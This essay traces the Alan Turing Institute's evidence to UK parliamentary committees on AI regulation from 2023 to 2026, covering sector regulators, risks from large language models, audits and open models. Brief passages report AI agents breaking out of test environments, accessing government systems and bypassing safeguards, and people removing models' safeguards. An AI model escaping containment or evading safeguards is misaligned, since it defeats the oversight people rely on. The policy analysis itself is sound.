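Florian Ostmann, the Institute's head of AI governance, defended the white paper's approach before the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October 2023. He appeared with Birtwistle and Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK. Lord Kamall asked whether sector regulators would handle large language models better than a single AI regulator. Ostmann replied that the real choice was between existing regulators and something new (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Some existing regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, already worked across all sectors.

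He gave two reasons for building on them. Much existing law applied to AI, even if Parliament had not written it with AI in mind. The risks also depended on the setting, since a model writing poetry is less dangerous than the same model recommending medical treatment. A regulator that knows medicine is better placed to write rules for the medical use.

Ostmann acknowledged that some regulators could not write their own rules, others had little power to demand information, and some had to go to court to enforce anything. Regulators also found it hard to share the results of investigations with each other, which he thought Parliament could fix fairly easily. He agreed with the other witnesses that the approach was "demanding in its conditions for success".

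Birtwistle thought the UK did not yet meet those conditions. No regulator covered recruitment and employment, and none supervised parts of central government such as benefits and tax. His main concern was the companies that develop foundation models. If a fault in such a model affects a medical device, the medicines regulator can require changes to that device, but it cannot make the developer fix the model for everyone else.

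Ostmann largely agreed when asked about this. He said the Financial Conduct Authority can hold a bank responsible for its customer service chatbot but often has no power over the company that made the underlying model. The bank may be unable to check the model properly if the developer will not explain how it was built. He saw value in requiring developers, "at the very least", to disclose or report information. He also mentioned a proposal for a central register of models.

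Holden was the most satisfied of the three with the law as it stood. She said many regulators already had enough power over large language models, and she wanted a thorough review of the risks before regulators got more. But she also wanted more money for regulators, and a central function that was independent of ministers and reported almost directly to Parliament. She admitted that independence would take more resources and parliamentary time.

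The panel therefore disagreed mainly about how soon the government should place legal duties on developers, and less about a new AI regulator than Kamall's question implied. Birtwistle had not decided whether the missing powers should go to a new body, the central function or existing regulators. Birtwistle wanted legal duties to build on the voluntary commitments that companies were about to make at the government's AI safety summit, and warned that rules would be harder to introduce once the economy depended on the models. Ostmann saw the same gap but was more cautious about how to fill it.

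### Was the Institute too close to the government?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at Bristol, observed in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023) that the first reactions to the white paper from bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society were critical to varying degrees. The Alan Turing Institute was more positive, which he thought predictable given its close links to the development of the policy.

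The Institute did have links to the government. It depended on public money, the government had paid for the 2022 study and used it, and the white paper named the AI Standards Hub, which the Institute helped to run, as a partner. Sanchez-Graells was not neutral either. His own consultation response, *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2023), argued that the plan would leave regulators unable to enforce the principles and lead to fragmented, uncertain regulation.

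But the Institute made much the same points about fragmentation and weak powers. It asked for a statutory duty, which ministers had postponed, and for independence and money that they had not offered. It would have left these requests out if it had only wanted to please the government. Leslie and Oswald, both on its staff, went further.

Sanchez-Graells's point is stronger when applied to what the Institute did not challenge. It accepted that existing regulators should lead, and most of its proposals would have made the government's plan work better. It could have reached that view honestly, because its researchers had spent years working with those regulators, and techUK shared the view. Still, a body that helps design a policy is not well placed to ask whether the government should have chosen a different one.

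### The outcome

The Commons committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023. The MPs accepted relying on existing regulators as a sensible start, since new bodies take time to set up, but thought the central function might need to be stronger. They asked the government to check whether regulators had enough money and the right powers. They also wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next parliamentary session, because with an election approaching, they thought a later bill was unlikely to become law before late 2025.

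These recommendations match much of what the Institute wanted, but other witnesses had asked for similar things. The committee quoted Holden and Birtwistle in its passage on coordination and capacity. The Institute can fairly claim to have been part of a broad consensus, but it would be hard to show that its evidence shaped the recommendations.

The government did not introduce the bill. It replied to the consultation in February 2024 with another document in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* series, which offered £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills and tools. There was still no statutory duty. Holden had told peers that the UK had about 95 regulators, so an equal split would have given each roughly £105,000. Birtwistle had suggested to MPs that the right comparison was with regulators such as the Office of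 Rail and Road, which had £36 million a year.

The Institute's public reaction was warm. Cosmina Dorobantu, co-director of the Public Policy Programme, told the Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comments for journalists, that the Institute welcomed the approach and looked forward to helping it succeed. Her short statement did not mention the missing duty. On the AI Standards Hub's website, Thomas and Krook discussed the changes and highlighted the Institute's work "shaping the white paper approach". Both reactions lend some support to Sanchez-Graells. The Institute had made its criticisms in formal submissions, and Dorobantu's public statement was encouraging even though the government had declined to act on the most important of them.

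In the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) statement, Birtwistle gave ministers credit for strengthening what had begun as a light-touch policy.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, however, judged £10 million to be far too little in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May. They had become more cautious about legislation and now asked the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved inadequate. The election campaign had already begun, so the ministers they had questioned for more than a year would not be the ones to act on the report.

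Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It kept the Conservatives' approach for almost everything else. In June 2025 Lord Vallance told a peer that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and that existing regulators were best placed to do it (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2025). The proposed AI Growth Lab would let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules in several sectors, which resembles the sandbox the Institute had wanted. Ministers had still not introduced a general AI bill by June 2026, when Lord Holmes called for one. In late 2026 the principles still appear to have no statutory duty behind them.

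## Evidence on large language models in 2023 and human rights in 2025

The Institute defended existing regulators in September 2023 as part of a longer submission to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee had also asked how large language models would develop over the next three years, what risks they posed and what the government could do. The Institute described its response as a synthesis of the views of researchers with expertise and interest in the subject.

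### The three-year forecast

The Institute did not expect a major technological breakthrough by 2026, except perhaps from models that combined text with images and other kinds of data. It still expected existing technology to have large effects as people found new uses for it. But it warned that nobody understood why larger models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as writing convincing poetry, or could predict what even larger models might do.

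The three years have now passed, and AI has advanced much further than the first part of this forecast suggested. In 2023 the Institute described models whose code was sometimes wrong or insecure and often needed human correction. Models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A peer who relied on the forecast would have prepared for too little change, even if one could defend it by taking "breakthrough" to mean a new kind of technology, since today's systems were developed from those of 2023.

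The warning about scale has held up much better. But the two statements together were almost impossible to prove wrong, and they gave the committee little idea which outcome to plan for. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, was more definite, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that the technology was underhyped. The computing power available to a single model had grown 100 million times in a decade, and he thought it might grow up to another million times in the next.

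Some of the Institute's smaller predictions were right. It expected developers to keep building larger models despite a shortage of chips, and to connect them to other software. It also feared that the growing share of online text generated by AI would spoil the data for training later models. That may have made developers' work harder, but it has not stopped rapid progress. The Institute expected the carbon footprint of language models to fall as researchers found ways to save energy, but less than two years later its director of ethics research complained to Parliament about an "irresponsible dash to build data centres".

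### Immediate and speculative risks

The Institute mapped the risks to the stages of an AI system's life, from design to long-term use, and said that the list was incomplete. It did not rank the risks, except to say that existential and other speculative risks deserved consideration but should not distract from bias, misinformation and malicious use, which were already causing harm.

The Institute's best argument was that the harm from misuse might arrive sooner than the benefits, because a company has to test a product before selling it to a hospital or a bank, while a fraudster can use a model that is often wrong. The Institute also cited an experiment in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and named companies unlikely to screen DNA orders.

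The boundary between immediate and speculative risks has since moved. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but in 2023 many people would have called the risk of such an escape speculative.

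The Institute had anticipated part of this. It called autonomous agents, which generate a series of tasks and work through them until they reach a goal, a "primary concern" because companies and open-source developers were putting so much money and effort into them. It thought these agents might greatly increase the number of scams. It also wanted "red lines" around some decisions that language models should not take for the foreseeable future.

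The concern was justified, but the proposal was too vague to act on. The Institute did not say which decisions it meant, and it listed red lines as a non-regulatory option, which left nobody to enforce them. Developers built general-purpose agents anyway. Agents are now common enough that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, defines them in the opening chapter of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

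### Information, audits and standards

The Institute thought AI was hard to forecast partly because companies kept so much secret. It suggested a voluntary scheme in which companies would tell a central government body what a model was for, how much computing power and what data they had used to train it, and how it performed in tests. That body would pass the information to policymakers and regulators. Three leading companies had already promised, in June 2023, to give the government early access to their models.

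The Institute also wanted academics to see some of this data, subject to rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, because most AI expertise outside industry was in universities. This access would clearly have benefited its own researchers.

The government could also track large purchases of graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train models. This would not depend on the goodwill of AI companies. However, the Institute noted elsewhere that many leading developers were based abroad, and British sales records would contain little information about a data centre in the United States.

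The Institute accepted that voluntary measures were not enough on their own. One option was for regulators to require audits. A company would have to explain how it had built and tested a system, and who was responsible for overseeing it. Auditors would learn more if they could examine the model's components than if they could only put questions to the finished system.

Another option was to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to produce evidence that a system had certain properties. An outside body with enough expertise and power would check the evidence. The Institute saw a case for making developers pay most of the cost, given how much they spent on building models. It did not choose between these possibilities. It was similarly cautious about licensing developers, and thought a register of those with the most sophisticated models was more feasible in the near term.

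Auditors also need standards to measure a system against. The AI Standards Hub had catalogued 345 standards relevant to AI, but none specifically covered how to develop or govern language models. Small businesses and charities struggled to find out which standards were in preparation, and often lacked the time or money to help develop them.

The submission was less consistent on liability. In its answer on the white paper, the Institute asked only for clarity. In a later answer, on unintended consequences, it suggested making the producers of large base models legally responsible for the models' outputs and effects, as David Leslie had proposed in June. Different researchers may have drafted the two answers.

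The Institute also doubted that looser rules would help British companies much. A company that sells in the European Union has to meet EU requirements anyway, so it may find it simplest to follow them everywhere.

### Open and closed models

The committee asked what would happen as open-source models spread. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, while the developer of a closed model controls access to it. The Institute argued that neither type was inherently safer.

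The Institute had good reasons for defending open models. Outsiders can inspect them, and most of the published research on the safety of language models had relied on them. Small companies can adapt them cheaply, including for languages other than English. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, but people had already found ways around those models' safeguards. The Institute acknowledged a greater risk that someone would retrain open models on harmful data to remove their safeguards. It wanted developers of both open and closed models to assess the possible harms before release.

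This comparison gives too little weight to whether a mistake can be undone. Hogarth told the committee that a closed system had something closer to an off switch, whereas nobody could recall an open model after its release. This matters for the Institute's own proposal for staged release, in which a developer would give a model first to researchers, regulators or auditors, then to a small part of the public, and finally to everyone, making changes along the way. After the last stage, the developer can still change a closed model but not the downloaded copies of an open one.

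### Jean Innes's evidence

Jean Innes, the Institute's incoming chief executive, appeared at the same hearing as Hogarth on 12 September 2023. She mainly argued that the country had to move quickly. "We do not have 12 years," she said, referring to the time Parliament took, with the help of an expert inquiry, to pass a law on embryology after the first use of in vitro fertilisation in 1978.

She named three short-term risks: mass disinformation, sudden effects on the labour market, and large, sophisticated cyberattacks. Her list was more useful to a busy committee than the submission's long survey of risks, and it included jobs, which the submission covered only briefly. She also saw opportunities in personalised teaching, especially where there were too few maths teachers, and in models that could write code.

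Innes stressed urgency but asked ministers for very little that was new. She supported regulation by sector with a central risk function, which the government had already proposed, and otherwise mostly urged people with different expertise to come together.

Lord Lipsey told Innes that people had once thought of the Institute as the "gold standard", but that he had noticed growing criticism of its sense of direction. Innes replied that she did not accept the criticisms, and cited the Institute's work with MI5 and the air traffic control service, and a new strategy from February 2023. The 2024 funding review still called for a clearer strategy.

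### The Lords report

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. The peers thought the government's approach to AI had become too focused on safety and risked missing opportunities, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024). They wanted ministers to promote those opportunities while dealing with near-term risks to security and society. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, highlighted their warning of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them.

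The Institute had made several of the same points. It had put near-term risks first, warned that a few companies could dominate the market, and quoted researchers who suspected that large companies were calling for regulation partly to raise their rivals' costs. The recommendations in techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* include central support for regulators, a review of liability, accredited standards and common auditing methods, all of which the Institute had raised.

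It is harder to say how much of this came from the Institute. Other witnesses wanted better support for regulators too, and Florian Ostmann shared his panel with two of them. The committee was also more enthusiastic about commercial opportunities than the Institute, whose submission gave more space to risks and ways to control them.

The government's reply did not satisfy the committee. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, told the science secretary that ministers had to go further and called their record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to Wiggin's *Generative AI and LLMs*. The Institute had listed copyright among the risks but not proposed a solution. The government had changed by 21 November 2024, when Stowell opened the debate on the report recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

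### David Leslie on AI and human rights

Leslie returned to Parliament on 2 July 2025 for the first hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry into AI and human rights. The uncorrected transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists him as a professor at Queen Mary University of London and the Institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research. He talked about the work of "my Turing team", but did not say that he was presenting an agreed Institute position. The committee had not yet opened its call for written evidence, so he was also helping members decide what to investigate.

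Leslie said that AI systems do things that would otherwise require human thought, but cannot be held responsible as a person can. He therefore wanted people to be able to trace the human decisions behind a system, including who chose its goal, its data and the test of whether it worked. He gave the example of a system that is 80 per cent accurate overall, but 98 per cent accurate for one group and 40 per cent for another. A developer who checks only the overall figure will miss the gap between the groups.

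For a fuller account, Leslie turned to a method that his team had largely written for the Council of Europe, which adopted it in 2024. It covers 17 areas of concern, including privacy, discrimination, education, work, the rights of children and democracy. An assessor considers how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether they could be restored to their earlier position, and how likely the harm is. He said that the public and policymakers still had to decide how much weight to give each factor.

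Leslie thought the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, had put the UK on a path towards better regulation. British officials and experts had played a central part in shaping its principles, which overlapped heavily with those of the 2023 white paper. Leslie had advised the Council of Europe on AI for years, so he was not a detached judge of the treaty. A treaty binds governments, so it would do little for someone harmed by a company unless Parliament turned it into domestic law.

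Leslie blamed weak enforcement for many of the problems in the UK. He called it "one of the scandals of the last few years" that regulators had not made proper use of laws on data protection, intellectual property and monopolies. He saw transparency and accountability as the easiest gaps to close, because Parliament could do so by imposing duties on the people who design or buy AI, without having to write rules for each technology.

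Ravi Naik, a solicitor who brings cases about data and AI, disagreed that accountability was easy. He said the Human Rights Act focuses on public bodies, while private companies control much of AI, and suing a company could cost more than £1 million. Naik was more convincing on this point, because a duty to keep good records does not help someone who cannot afford to go to court.

Leslie said an AI bill should provide for transparency and accountability throughout a system's life and require a risk assessment before use. He recommended that members study Lord Holmes's bill for a new AI authority, but did not say the UK should have a single AI regulator. He also wanted existing regulators to share their expertise, much as the Institute had proposed in 2022.

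Leslie's comments on the future of the technology were weaker. He called claims about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, unscientific, vague and misleading, arguing that language models were statistical tools that predicted the next words. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that such a model has rights, but weak evidence about how capable one can become. Models that Leslie would have described in the same way now do original mathematics. When Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, asked whether general intelligence might emerge later, Leslie said that nobody should be in the business of prediction.

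He was more alert to what agents might soon do. He warned that someone could cheaply deploy chatbots that pose as sympathetic strangers, befriend people online and gradually change their opinions. He also criticised the race to speed up military decisions with AI, the same month ministers asked the Institute to concentrate on defence.

### The two committee reports of 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its conclusions on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It called for an AI bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a new regulator. In the announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel, now the committee's chair, said there should be a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

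This was a clear break with the Institute's support for existing regulators in 2023. The MPs and peers found that the law was patchy and that no single body coordinated regulation. At least 13 regulators had some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In 2021 Baroness Hamwee, then on a different committee, had asked Leslie who the regulator should be. She was now a member of the committee that answered the question.

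The committee was closer to Leslie on what the law should require. It wanted to move responsibility from the organisations that use AI systems to the companies that create them. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties on developers and a ban on using AI to infer emotions. In 2021, Leslie had named emotion detection as a candidate for prohibition. However, the report's summary mentions neither him nor the Institute, and the committee's special adviser was Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, so the similarities do not show that he influenced the recommendations.

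The Commons business committee reached its conclusions much faster. It began its inquiry on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It then questioned four leading AI companies, government officials and the AI Security Institute, the government body that grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. The Alan Turing Institute did not appear on those panels. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the government's powers and rules.

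Several of the gaps concern matters that the Institute had hoped to handle voluntarily or had offered only as options:

| Subject | The Institute in 2023 | The business committee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary information sharing | Statutory powers of access |
| Safety claims | Mandatory audits as one option | Independent verification |
| Incidents | Systematic collection and analysis | Mandatory reporting |
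| Open models | Neither type inherently safer | Stronger safeguards for irreversible release |

The MPs differed most from the Institute in wanting a power to stop an AI system. The Institute had proposed checks before release and monitoring afterwards, but had not said who could halt a model that failed them. The MPs also wanted controls on training and on companies' internal use of models, which would apply before any customer used the product. The 2023 white paper had no equivalent.

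The human rights committee was mainly concerned with people who suffer discrimination, surveillance or an unfair decision and cannot get redress, while the business committee concentrated on the most capable models. A single regulator could cover both, but it would need specialists in equality law as well as people who can test whether an agent will escape.

Ministers have not committed to either plan. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, expressed doubts about "static forms of regulation" in his February evidence, which appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In a letter to the business committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that safety and security were the government's overriding priority, but promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".
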